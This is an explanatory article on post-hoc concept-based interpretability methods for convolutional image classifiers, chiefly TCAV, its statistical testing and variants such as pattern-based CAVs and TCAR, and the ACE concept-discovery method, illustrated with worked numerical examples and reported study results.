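# Post-hoc concept-based explanation of convolutional networks: methods, data needs and computing cost

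## What does it mean to explain a trained convolutional network by concepts?

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by passing it through a series of layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers from the set before it. The last layer gives one score per class, such as "zebra" or "fire engine", and the class with the highest score is the prediction. During training, an algorithm adjusts millions of weights until the scores match the labels of a large image collection, so no programmer writes the rules that lead from pixels to scores. Someone who inspects the trained network will find only arrays of numbers, even if it classifies very well.

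Concept-based explanation methods relate the numbers inside a trained convolutional network to properties people recognise in images, such as stripes, wheels or faces. Newer kinds of vision model now compete with convolutional networks, but *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) notes that convolutional networks are still widely used in practical applications.

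### From an image to a class score

A colour image enters the network as a grid of, say, 224 by 224 pixels, with three values at each pixel for red, green and blue. The first convolutional layer slides a filter, a small block of weights, across this grid. At every position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products, so a large sum means the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. Many networks then set negative sums to zero. The numbers a layer produces for an image are called the layer's activations.

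Each of a layer's many filters produces a grid of activations called an activation map. These maps stack into a block of height × width × channels. One channel is called a unit, though papers also call it a filter or a neuron. Later layers apply their own filters to the previous layer's maps.

Suppose a layer's output for the image has height 14, width 14 and 512 channels. The layer then has 512 units with 196 activations each. Some methods keep this shape because the position of an activation shows roughly which part of the image produced it. Others flatten the output into a vector, a single list of width × height × channels numbers, here 100,352. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) does this. The vector represents the image as one point in a space with 100,352 axes.

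The rest of the network computes the class scores from this vector. Let *f*ₗ(*x*) be the activations of image *x* at layer *l*, and let *h*ₗ,ₖ be the function that the later layers apply to them to compute the score of class *k*. The score is then *h*ₗ,ₖ(*f*ₗ(*x*)). *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) bases a common notation for the field on this split. The user chooses the layer at which to split the network, and this choice affects how easily some concepts can be detected. Kim and colleagues found that simple linear classifiers could detect colours from the activations of almost any layer, whereas objects and people became easier to detect in later layers.

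### Forward pass, backward pass and gradient

Running an image through the network from pixels to scores is called a forward pass. It produces the score but does not show which input numbers the score depends on. One way to find out is to change one number slightly and run the network again. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which one pixel's red value in a picture of a cat rises from 232 to 233 and the cat score falls from 96.5% to 96.4%. Dividing the change in the score by the change in the input gives a rate, which is negative in this case.

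Repeating this for all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image would take 150,528 more forward passes. A backward pass computes all the rates at once, working back from the score through the layers with the chain rule of calculus. The list of these rates is the gradient. Training uses the same computation to adjust the weights, which stay fixed during an explanation.

The backward pass can also stop at an inner layer. It then gives one rate for each of the 100,352 activations in the example above. Several concept methods need these rates. They apply only to very small changes and to one image, so a different zebra photograph will generally have a different gradient.

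### A concept as a unit and as a direction

Imagine a layer with just two units, each giving one number per image. In the easiest case unit 1 is high for striped images and near zero for all others, so that reading this one unit is enough to detect stripes. But the layer might also behave like this:

| Image shows | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Dots | 3 | 0 | 3 |
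| Wheels | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Now neither unit detects stripes, because unit 1 is higher for dots than for stripes and unit 2 is higher for wheels. Their sum is highest for stripes, and it is proportional to how far an image lies along the diagonal between the two axes. That diagonal is a direction in the layer's activation space. Scaled to length one, it is the vector (0.71, 0.71).

Combining a concept's direction with the gradient of a class score shows how the concept affects that score. Suppose the score is twice unit 1 minus unit 2, so its gradient is (2, −1). A small step along the stripe direction changes the score at the rate 0.71 × 2 − 0.71 × 1 = 0.71, so more "stripes" means a higher score. Raising unit 2 alone would lower the score, so inspecting only that unit would give the wrong sign for the effect of stripes.

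The toy layer has three patterns but only two units, so the patterns cannot each have their own unit. Researchers call this superposition and suspect that it is widespread in real networks. The review *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) describes how the first methods matched concepts with single filters, and how TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, by Kim and colleagues) and Net2Vec soon after learned a weight for every unit instead. The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Net2Vec experiments showed that combinations of filters identify a concept better than the best single filter, and that one filter can contribute to several concepts.

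Colin and colleagues compared units with learned directions in three online experiments with 481 participants. Each trial showed nine images that strongly activated a unit or direction beside nine contrasting images, and the participant picked which of two further images belonged with the first nine. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. In ResNet50, a common convolutional network, participants were right 85.1% of the time for directions and 76.2% for units. In the older VGG16, the figures were 81.5% and 77.1%. These results come from trials in which the researchers matched the contrasting images by category, so that participants couldn't succeed just by telling monkeys from cars, for example, though the researchers' inspection suggested that the matching worked only partly. The advantage of directions was clearer in deeper layers.

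The nine-point gap is real but not huge. People recognised what many single units respond to, so naming units is still worthwhile. On a gradient-based measure of relevance to the network's output, the directions scored about the same as the units in ResNet50 and slightly higher in VGG16.

### What "post-hoc" leaves out

A post-hoc method explains a trained network without changing its weights. It may still train a separate model. TCAV, for example, fits a small linear classifier to the network's activations, but this classifier does not affect the network's predictions.

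The alternative to post-hoc explanation is to build the concepts into the network. A concept bottleneck model has a layer in which each unit stands for one concept, such as "hooked beak", and it computes the class from those units. The original supervised version needs training images annotated with concepts as well as classes. Other built-in designs compare parts of an image with stored examples, or prototypes. Concept whitening, which Li describes in *Detecting Concepts*, can start from an existing network but is not post-hoc, because it replaces one of the network's layers. Despite their name, Kůr and colleagues class "post-hoc concept bottleneck models" with the built-in models, because they route the prediction itself through concepts.

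Poeta and colleagues regard post-hoc methods as the only option when a network already exists and its owner cannot or will not change it. These methods do not reduce the network's accuracy, but nothing in its training required it to use the concepts in the explanation. A bottleneck model does compute its prediction from its concept units, but Lee and colleagues report a recurring criticism that these units can come to carry other information that helps the classification. When this happens, which is known as leakage, the unit labelled "beak" no longer represents only beaks.

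### How a concept explanation differs from a saliency map

The most familiar post-hoc explanation of an image classifier is the saliency map, which uses pixels rather than concepts. It shows the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels as a picture, in which bright pixels are those where a small change would alter the score most. Each map explains the score for one image, so it is a local explanation. A global explanation covers a whole class or the whole network, for example how "zebra" scores generally respond to stripes.

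Kim and colleagues give the example of two cat photographs whose saliency maps differ in how brightly the ears light up. It is hard to tell from these maps how much ears matter for the class "cat", and a user who wants to know has to look through many more. The user also cannot direct the map to a property of interest. If a zebra's flank lights up, the map shows the location but not whether the cause is the stripes, the contrast between black and white, or the outline of the body.

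An experiment in the same paper tested whether saliency maps help people see what a network relies on. The researchers trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. For some networks, the captions were often wrong. Testing the networks on pictures without captions gave an estimate of whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty online workers then used saliency maps to rate how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, barely better than chance, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The workers saw only two types of saliency map and no concept explanations, so the result is evidence against those maps but does not by itself show that people would do better with TCAV.

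Concept methods share some of the weaknesses of pixel-based explanations. TCAV also relies on a gradient, though at an inner layer instead of at the pixels, and Mucsányi and colleagues list it among the methods that partly replace the network with a linear approximation. The gradient describes how the network's output responds to a tiny change, but this does not fully explain a prediction. The two kinds of explanation can also be combined. For example, ICE, which discovers concepts, highlights where each concept appears in an image and shows how much it contributes to that image's prediction.

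### Three questions, three meanings of "concept"

Post-hoc concept methods do not all answer the same question, and "concept" changes its meaning with the question.

A user who suspects that a class depends on a particular concept can check this with TCAV. The user chooses a set of example images, and the concept is whatever property these images have in common. The user can test any property that pictures can illustrate, including those that are not among the network's class labels, but learns nothing about properties they did not think of.

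Users who don't suspect a particular concept can ask which concepts the network uses. ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation) and the factorisation methods search the activations for recurring patterns. Each pattern is treated as a concept and shown to the user as a group of similar images or image regions. Nobody has to label concepts in advance, but a person still has to decide what each group shows, and Lee and colleagues warn that some groups may make no sense to anyone.

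The remaining question is what an individual unit of the network responds to. Network Dissection compares the unit's activation map with images in which people have marked features such as objects, materials and colours. A concept here is a label from a fixed list, together with the image areas that carry it. Poeta and colleagues point out that the method can therefore miss a unit that responds to something recognisable if the labelled collection does not contain it.

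Whether a network detects a concept and whether its output depends on that concept are separate questions. A unit that responds to stripes shows that the network detects them, but the zebra score may or may not depend on that unit.

### Four bodies of images

Much confusion about these methods comes from the word "data", which can refer to several collections of images with different jobs. For the question whether "zebra" depends on stripes, they are:

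| Images | Job | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | Fixed the network's weights before any explanation began | The 1,281,167 training images of ImageNet-1K, a standard collection with 1,000 classes |
| Concept set | Defines the concept | Photographs of striped shirts, awnings and fabrics |
| Random set | Provides the contrast to the concept set | Arbitrary photographs |
| Class images | Supply the scores whose dependence on the concept is in question | Photographs of zebras |

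This example involves two separate rounds of training. The network was first trained on the training set. The concept set and the random set then train only the small linear classifier that finds the stripe direction. These two sets can be much smaller than the training set, and in an example that Li reproduces, each contains 50 images. The user can collect new images for the concept set, since they need not resemble anything the network learned from. Class images often do come from the training set, as in Kim and colleagues' zebra example.

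If zebra photographs were used as the concept set, the resulting direction would point towards zebras as a whole, including their legs and the savannah grass around them, so a strong effect on the zebra score would reveal very little about stripes.

Other methods need different images. ACE searches the class images for concepts, while Network Dissection needs images with labelled regions, such as those in Broden, a dataset built for it. The images passed through the network to produce an explanation are together called the probe dataset. In the zebra example, the probe dataset consists of the concept set, the random set and the class images. It includes training images only if the user takes images for these sets from the training set.

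## How does TCAV test whether a class depends on a named concept?

TCAV tests whether a class in a trained network depends on a concept that the user has illustrated with example images. It calculates the fraction of the class's images for which a small step towards the concept would raise the class score. To do this, it finds a direction for the concept, computes the class score's rate of change along that direction for each image of the class, and counts the images for which the rate is positive.

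### From example images to a direction

The user starts with a concept set, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random photographs. Kim and colleagues took some concept sets from labelled collections and others from an image search engine. For the class "dumbbell", they used 30 search results per concept.

The striped and random images pass through the network, and each gives a point in the activation space of one chosen layer. A linear classifier fitted to these points finds a list of weights *w* and an offset *b* such that *w* · *a* + *b* is positive for the activations *a* of striped images and negative for those of random images. The boundary between the two sides is the hyperplane where this sum is zero. The weight vector *w* is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the striped side. Scaled to length one, it is the concept activation vector (CAV), written *v* below.

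A clean split between the two sets proves little, because in a space with 100,352 axes a hyperplane can separate almost any two groups of 50 points, including two groups of arbitrary photographs. Kim and colleagues therefore measured the classifier's accuracy on images they had not used to fit it. High accuracy on those images is evidence that the layer distinguishes stripes from other things.

Ranking images by how closely their activations align with a CAV helps show what the CAV has captured. Among pictures of stripes, a "CEO" CAV ranked three pinstripe images highest, possibly because the CEO photographs showed suits and ties. A "model women" CAV ranked three images of women wearing neckties highest. A CAV can therefore capture properties that the user did not have in mind.

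### From a direction to a score

For each class image, TCAV measures how fast the class score changes when the image's activations move along the CAV. With the network split at layer *l* as before, so that *h*ₗ,ₖ computes the class score from the activations *f*ₗ(*x*), the concept sensitivity is

*S*(*x*) = lim (ε → 0) [*h*ₗ,ₖ(*f*ₗ(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*ₗ,ₖ(*f*ₗ(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*ₗ,ₖ(*f*ₗ(*x*)) · *v*

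The middle expression is the change in the score after a step of size ε along the CAV, divided by ε, as ε approaches zero. The right-hand expression gives the same number as the dot product of the gradient and the CAV, so one backward pass per image is enough. As Li explains, the sign of *S* depends only on the angle between the gradient and the CAV, and is positive below 90 degrees and negative above.

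The TCAV score is then a proportion:

TCAV score = (number of class images with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of class images)

A small example with made-up numbers shows the calculation. Suppose the layer has two units. Three striped images have the activations (4, 3), (1, 7) and (5, 6), and three random images have (3, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1). A support vector machine is a classifier that chooses the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups. Here it puts the boundary where 4 × unit 1 + 3 × unit 2 = 18.5. The left-hand side is 25, 25 and 38 for the striped images, and 12, 12 and 7 for the random images. Dividing the weights (4, 3) by their length, 5, gives the CAV (0.8, 0.6).

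Suppose also that the later layers compute the zebra score as unit 1 + 6 × unit 2 − (unit 2)². The score always rises at rate 1 with unit 1. With unit 2 it changes at the rate 6 − 2 × unit 2, so unit 2 helps the zebra score up to a value of 3 and hurts it beyond that. Five zebra photographs then give:

| Zebra image | Activations | Zebra score | Gradient | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 1) | 11 | (1, 4) | 0.8 + 2.4 = 3.2 |
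| B | (5, 2) | 13 | (1, 2) | 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0 |
| C | (4, 3) | 13 | (1, 0) | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 |
| D | (6, 3.5) | 14.75 | (1, −1) | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |
| E | (7, 5) | 12 | (1, −4) | 0.8 − 2.4 = −1.6 |

Moving image A's activations 0.1 along the CAV, to (6.08, 1.06), raises its score from 11 to about 11.32. This matches the rise predicted from its sensitivity of 3.2, which is 0.1 × 3.2 = 0.32.

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. This means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for 80% of these images. It doesn't mean that stripes make up 80% of the zebra score, or that removing them would lower it by 80%. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) interpret values near 1 as a mostly positive influence, values near 0.5 as neutral and values near 0 as mostly negative. Image D, with a sensitivity of only 0.2, counts as much as image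 A. Schnoor and colleagues propose a smooth replacement for this all-or-nothing count.

In practice, TCAV scores are often close to 0 or 1. Captum's *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a tutorial for an open-source explanation library, applies the method to 50 zebra photographs, with 120 images in each concept set and each random set. Across three layers and two random sets, the score for stripes is always 1.00 or 0.98, so at most one of the 50 photographs has a sensitivity that isn't positive. The tutorial departs slightly from the published formula by averaging gradients along a path that ends at the image's activations, instead of using only the gradient at those activations.

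### Telling a real effect from an accident

Any two groups of photographs yield a CAV, and any CAV yields a TCAV score, so even an arbitrary set of photographs used as the "concept" gets a score. The score for a sensible concept can also vary with the random set used for comparison. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that it may be 0.7 with one random set and 0.5 with another.

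Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the whole procedure, typically 500 times, with a new random set each time. They keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5, which they check with a two-sided t-test. For *n* runs with mean score *m* and standard deviation *s*, the test statistic is

*t* = (*m* − 0.5) / (*s* / √*n*)

The test is two-sided because a TCAV score can also be reliably below 0.5, which means the concept tends to lower the class score. To limit false positives, Kim and colleagues add a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They divide by two, so at the usual threshold of 0.05 the p-value must be below 0.025.

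The test removed some misleading results in the TCAV experiments. At certain layers, "dotted" had a high TCAV score for zebras but failed the test. In all the results that passed, "striped" was the most important of the textures compared for zebras.

With enough runs, a concept can pass the test even if its mean score is only slightly above 0.5. Suppose the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.10. With 10 runs, *t* is about 1.6, well short of the roughly 2.7 required. With 500 runs and the same mean and spread, *t* is about 11 and the concept passes easily, but it still pushes barely more than half of the images towards the class. Users should therefore look at the size of the score as well as the p-value. The runs also share one concept set, so the test cannot detect a problem with that set, such as all the "striped" photographs happening to show shirts.

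Many users compare a concept's scores with those of meaningless concepts instead of with the fixed value of 0.5. In Li's procedure, the user collects at least ten random sets and computes a score for the concept against each. The user then computes the same number of scores from CAVs in which a random set replaces the concept set, and compares the two groups with a two-sample t-test. Unlike the comparison with 0.5, this test accounts for how widely the scores of meaningless directions vary. Li also sets the Bonferroni divisor to the number of concepts tested, whereas Kim and colleagues always use two.

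The Captum tutorial compares the scores for stripes with those of the random sets in the same pairs. The two scores in each pair add up to one, so this is close to a test against 0.5. The tutorial then repeats the comparison with a random set in place of the stripes, to check that the difference is not significant. It uses four random sets, and the sample call on the page for Kim and colleagues' software package uses two random runs. Anyone who copies these examples will run a much weaker test than the one in the 2017 paper.

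### Relative CAVs

In the zebra example that Li reproduces, "striped" passed the significance test and "dotted" failed, but "zigzagged" also passed, even though zebras aren't known for zigzags. A likely reason is that striped and zigzagged photographs share features, such as hard edges and repeated bands, that distinguish them from arbitrary photographs. Their CAVs then point in similar directions, and comparing each concept with random images cannot separate the two.

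A relative CAV replaces the random images with images of a second concept. For example, the classifier can be trained to separate striped images from zigzagged ones. Features that the two groups share then no longer help it, and the resulting direction runs from zigzags towards stripes. With more than two concepts, the negative set combines the images of all the others, so comparing stripes with dots and meshes uses all the dotted and meshed images as negatives. The later steps stay the same.

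A relative score only compares one concept with another, whereas an ordinary score compares a concept with random images. The CAV for stripes against dots is the CAV for dots against stripes with its sign reversed. Every sensitivity therefore changes sign too, and the two scores add up to one unless some sensitivity is exactly zero. If stripes score 0.9, dots must score 0.1, even if dots would also have raised the zebra score when compared with random images. A low relative score therefore does not show that a concept lowers the class score.

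Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their experiments, including a survey of two widely used networks, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Of the concepts they tested, red mattered most for fire engines, Siberian huskies for dogsleds, and arms for dumbbells. They also found associations that the networks' owners might not want. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the score for "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to race, although nobody had labelled the training images by gender or race.

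### Experiments with a known or expected answer

Findings like the one about fire engines are plausible, but nobody knows independently what GoogLeNet relies on. To fill this gap, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on the captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, using a different level of caption noise for each network. At a noise level of 30%, each picture had a 30% chance of carrying a random word such as "rabbit" instead of the correct caption. They computed one CAV from the pictures of a class and another from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels. They compared the TCAV scores for both with each network's accuracy on pictures without captions.

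All four networks still recognised cabs without captions, and all four had a high TCAV score for the picture concept. For cucumbers, some networks relied on the caption and others on the picture. As the captions became less reliable, both the accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture concept rose. This is good evidence that TCAV can separate two very different sources of information. The evidence is weaker for finer distinctions, such as stripes against zigzags, because a caption and a photograph have almost nothing in common, and the researchers judged the match between accuracy and TCAV scores from plotted curves for only two classes.

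The saliency-map study used the same networks, but only those with 0% and 100% noise. Each worker did six tasks, one for every combination of class and map type. In each task, the worker saw four pictures with their maps and then gave ratings on ten-point scales. Workers were correct 52% of the time overall, but whenever one type of map conveyed the more important concept correctly, the other type did not. For cabs in the network trained with correct captions, workers rated the caption as more important, although the network relied mainly on the picture. In more than half of the conditions, the ratings either did not differ significantly between the concepts or were higher for the wrong one.

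Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on a medical task for which an expert could supply the right answer. They applied it to a network that predicts the severity of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors grade from 0 (absent) to 4 (most severe) by signs visible in photographs of the retina. They used these signs as the concepts. At grade 4, the results agreed with medical practice, with high scores for the relevant signs and a low score for an irrelevant one.

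At level 1, microaneurysms, a typical sign of that level, scored high as expected, but HMA, a type of aneurysm more common at level 2, also scored relatively high. Consistent with this, the network often graded level 1 images as level 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less weight at level 1.

Kim and colleagues treat the high HMA score as consistent with the network's grading errors. The score shows that a step towards HMA raises the level 1 score, but this alone doesn't explain why the network grades level 1 images as level 2. A more modest interpretation fits better: the network doesn't distinguish the signs of level 1 from those of level 2. Testing whether HMA causes the errors would require changing how the network uses HMA and grading the images again, and the paper reports no such test.

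### Is the classifier's direction the concept's direction?

TCAV treats the CAV as the direction in which activations move when a concept becomes more present. But the CAV comes from the classifier's weights, which give the direction that best separates two groups of images. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show in *Navigating Neural Space* that these two directions can differ a lot.

Suppose the activation of unit 2 equals an image's brightness, and the activation of unit 1 equals the brightness, plus 2 if the image has stripes. Brightness varies widely, so unit 1 alone is a poor detector of stripes. But unit 1 minus unit 2 is exactly 2 for every striped image and 0 for every other, so a good stripe classifier will have weights proportional to (1, −1), where the negative weight on unit 2 cancels the brightness. Adding stripes to an image, however, changes only unit 1, so the direction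 of the concept is (1, 0).

This can produce a false result in TCAV. Suppose a class score equals the activation of unit 2, so stripes have no effect on it. The scaled CAV is (0.71, −0.71), so the sensitivity is −0.71 for every image and the TCAV score is 0, which a user would read as a strong negative influence. The significance test would not detect this error, because fresh random sets would lead to the same wrong direction.

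Pahde and colleagues turn the calculation round. Instead of predicting the concept label from the activations, they predict each activation from the label. With *t* for the label, cov for covariance and σ² for variance, the result is the pattern-based CAV:

*v* ∝ cov(activations, *t*) / σ²(*t*) = (mean activations of the concept images) − (mean activations of the other images)

The second expression holds because the label has only two values. In the brightness example, the difference of means is (2, 0), the correct direction, as long as both sets are equally bright on average. If the striped photographs are brighter on average, the difference includes the extra brightness, so the calculation cancels only distractions that vary independently of the concept.

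Even in the five-zebra example, the score changes if the concept vector is calculated as a difference of means instead of with a support vector machine. The striped images have the mean (3.33, 5.33) and the random ones (1.33, 1.67). The difference is (2, 3.67), or (0.48, 0.88) after scaling to unit length, which is about 25 degrees from the support vector machine's (0.8, 0.6). The sensitivity of image D falls from 0.2 to −0.4, so the TCAV score drops from 0.8 to 0.6 for the same images.

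Pahde and colleagues tested which direction is more accurate in real networks by using images that differ in a single concept. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, raised the brightness of hand X-rays, and generated artificial birds whose parts they could swap. They treated the change in activations between the versions of an image with and without the concept as the true direction. Pattern-based CAVs were closer to it than the support vector machine's CAVs in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and for all three datasets. This reference direction is itself a difference of activations, so it resembles the pattern-based calculation. But it also describes what happens in the network when the concept appears, which is what a sensitivity test needs.

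They also computed TCAV scores for the artificial birds. Each of the ten classes had one defining part, such as a particular wing, and all other parts varied at random, so a network could recognise the class only by that part. The part's TCAV score for that class should therefore be far from 0.5. Pattern-based CAVs reached the greatest possible distance in all three networks. CAVs from classifiers matched this in ResNet18 but fell short in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. For wings in VGG16, noise in the CAV sometimes gave the sensitivity the wrong sign. Distance from 0.5 is a lenient measure because a score of 0 counts as perfect even when the correct score is 1.

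Pahde and colleagues also tried to repair the skin-lesion networks by retraining them with a penalty for using the timestamp direction. This goes beyond post-hoc explanation because it changes the weights. In VGG16, the share of pixel relevance on the timestamp dropped from 62% to 26% with the pattern-based CAV, but only to between 54% and 60% with CAVs from four kinds of classifier. In ResNet18, the choice of CAV made almost no difference.

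Pahde and colleagues acknowledge that classifier weights remain the better choice for deciding whether an image contains a concept, because the classifier was fitted to separate images. They are also still common. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, the original TCAV software uses a linear support vector machine by default, and logistic regression is another frequent option. A more recent estimator, FastCAV, subtracts the mean of all images from the mean of the concept images. The overall mean lies on the line between the two group means, so the resulting vector has the same direction as the pattern-based CAV and differs only in length.

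### Concepts that no plane separates

These calculations assume that a concept has a single direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give an example where it may not. A network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras has to separate the four classes, but its training doesn't require it to put the two striped animals on the same side of a plane. In a layer with two units, tigers might cluster around (0, 0), zebras around (4, 4), lions around (4, 0) and cows around (0, 4). No straight line separates tigers and zebras from lions and cows. The difference of means also fails because both groups have their mean at (2, 2).

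Stripes are still easy to recognise in this layer, because striped animals occupy two clusters of their own. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent the concept by a region instead of a direction. They use a kernel, a function κ(*a*, *a*′) that is large when two points are close together and small when they are far apart. The concept density at a point *a* is

ρ(*a*) = (average κ between *a* and the concept images) − (average κ between *a* and the images without the concept)

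The density is positive near the tigers and zebras and negative near the lions and cows. The concept activation region is the part of the space where the density is positive. In practice, a support vector machine with the same kernel is used to find the region's curved border, so that each new point doesn't have to be compared with every example. The TCAR score is the share of class images whose activations lie inside the region.

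The researchers compared regions with planes on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of 200 bird species. For each concept, they used 200 examples that contained it and 200 that didn't. Regions classified new examples substantially more accurately than planes, especially in the later layers. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the number of axes. Early layers have so many axes that a plane can usually separate the 400 examples. In later layers, the number of axes is closer to the number of examples, and a plane often fails to separate them.

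They also compared both scores with the proportion of each class's examples that carry the concept according to human annotations. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement:

| Data | TCAR score | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that TCAR describes the association between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV. They note, for example, that TCAV linked American crows with yellow wings. But the comparison favours TCAR, because the two scores measure different things. TCAR estimates from the layer's activations what fraction of a class's images contain the concept, without using the gradient of the class score. TCAV estimates whether more of the concept would raise that score. If every zebra photograph contained grass, the TCAR score for grass would be near 1,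 even in a network whose zebra score does not depend on grass.

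## How does ACE find concepts that nobody has named?

TCAV can test only concepts that someone has thought of and collected pictures for. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) points out that the possible concepts are unlimited and that people may pick the wrong ones to test. Its method, ACE, cuts photographs of a class into pieces, groups the pieces that have similar activations, and uses each group as a concept set for TCAV.

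### Three requirements for a concept

Ghorbani and colleagues find "concept" difficult to define precisely, so they set three requirements instead. The first is meaningfulness, which means that an example should make sense on its own and different people should see the same thing in it. A piece of an image that shows a wheel meets this requirement, but a single pixel does not. The second is coherency, which means that the examples of a concept look alike and differ from those of other concepts. The third is importance, which means that the network needs the concept to be present to predict the class correctly.

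A person could satisfy the first two requirements by cutting out every meaningful piece of every photograph and sorting the pieces by hand. ACE automates this work but makes some errors. It measures importance with the TCAV score, which is a weaker test than the requirement because a small step towards a concept can raise the class score even if the network doesn't need that concept.

### From photographs to segments

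In the published experiments, the researchers applied ACE to Inception-V3 on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, using 50 random training photographs per class. SLIC, a fast segmentation algorithm, divides each photograph into regions of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Because concepts differ in size, SLIC runs three times per photograph, producing 15, 50 and 80 segments. In a photograph from the "police van" class, one of the 15 large segments might contain most of a door, one of the 50 a wheel, and one of the 80 a patch of asphalt. The three runs give 145 segments per photograph, or 7,250 for each class.

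More accurate segmentation algorithms than SLIC existed at the time, but they used deep networks, needed more computation and mostly couldn't work at several resolutions. SLIC considers only colour and position, so some of its segments contain half a wheel and a bit of road.

The network accepts only images of a fixed size, but a segment can have any shape. ACE therefore surrounds the segment with a uniform grey and enlarges the result to the input size without preserving its proportions. This makes a distant wheel about as large as one in the foreground, so the two are easier to group. In one case, ACE assigned two car windows to the same concept even though one was twice as big.

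### From segments to concepts

ACE passes each enlarged segment through the network up to a late layer called mixed_8. The method relies on an earlier finding that, in the late layers of networks trained on large image collections, the straight-line distance between two images' activations is a good measure of how similar the images look to people. Ghorbani and colleagues tried several layers and found that earlier ones were better at matching colours and textures, later ones were better at matching objects, and mixed_8 was the best compromise.

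K-means clustering then sorts the segments into 25 groups. The algorithm starts with 25 provisional centres, assigns every segment to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its segments, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Ideally, the wheels of the police vans end up in one group and the patches of asphalt in another. In the researchers' tests, K-means gave better results than two clustering algorithms that do not need the number of groups in advance.

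K-means assigns every segment to a cluster, even a segment that resembles no other. ACE therefore keeps only the 40 segments nearest to each cluster's centre, out of an average of 290. At most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments remain.

ACE also discards whole clusters that are too rare or too small. With 50 photographs, a cluster survives if its segments come from more than 25 of them. It also survives if they come from at least 13 photographs and number more than 50, or if there are more than 100 segments. The limits of 50 and 100 must refer to the cluster's size before the cut to 40, although the paper describes the cut first. With made-up counts, the rules work like this for police vans:

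| Cluster | Segments before the cut | Photographs they come from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 310 | 48 | Kept: more than half of the photographs |
| Blue lights | 70 | 18 | Kept: more than a quarter, and more than 50 segments |
| Faces | 110 | 11 | Kept: more than 100 segments |
| Watermark | 30 | 10 | Discarded |
| Grass | 45 | 1 | Discarded |

TCAV then uses each surviving cluster as a concept set and computes its score for "police van". In the published result, the van's tyres and the police logo are among the four highest-scoring concepts. Asphalt easily forms a cluster because it appears in almost every photograph of the class, but it was not important.

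Users often change the published settings. The accompanying software, *ACE* (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019), includes an example command that uses GoogLeNet, an earlier layer (mixed4c) and 40 random sets per concept, although its instructions recommend only that there be more than 20. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, keeps the 50 images and the three segmentations but by default uses mixed4c and forms only 10 clusters. A tyre cluster may therefore merge with another or disappear when someone else runs ACE on the same class with different settings.

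### Do people recognise the concepts?

Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether concepts were coherent by showing participants six images and asking them to pick the one that did not belong. Fifteen questions used concepts from ACE and fifteen used hand-labelled concepts from Broden. The 30 participants chose correctly 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for the hand-labelled ones. ACE's concepts are clearly coherent, but the test was too easy to show which source is better, since both scores were close to 100%.

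Another 30-person experiment tested whether the concepts were meaningful. Participants saw four segments of one concept beside four random segments from the same class, and picked the concept as the more meaningful group 95.6% of the time. They then described it in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% gave one of the two most common words. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". People roughly agreed on what they saw, but it could be unclear from the segments whether the concept was the whole person or only a part.

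Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, gave 41 participants a harder task. Participants saw an image with one highlighted region, alongside five concepts from the same class, and had to choose the concept the region belonged to. They chose correctly 43% of the time with ACE's concepts and 70% of the time with those from the researchers' own method, which gets its segments from a model trained on outlines that people had checked or drawn. Participants found only 46% of ACE's concepts recognisable.

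The drop from 99% to 43% is large, but the tasks differ. In the intruder task, people only had to spot the image that didn't belong with five similar ones, whereas Grobrügge and colleagues asked people to tell the concepts of a single class apart. They also used a different network, ResNet50, and the ten highest-scoring concepts of each class. Their task is closer to how people use ACE, since a user who wants to understand the class "police van" gets a list of its concepts and has to work out how they differ.

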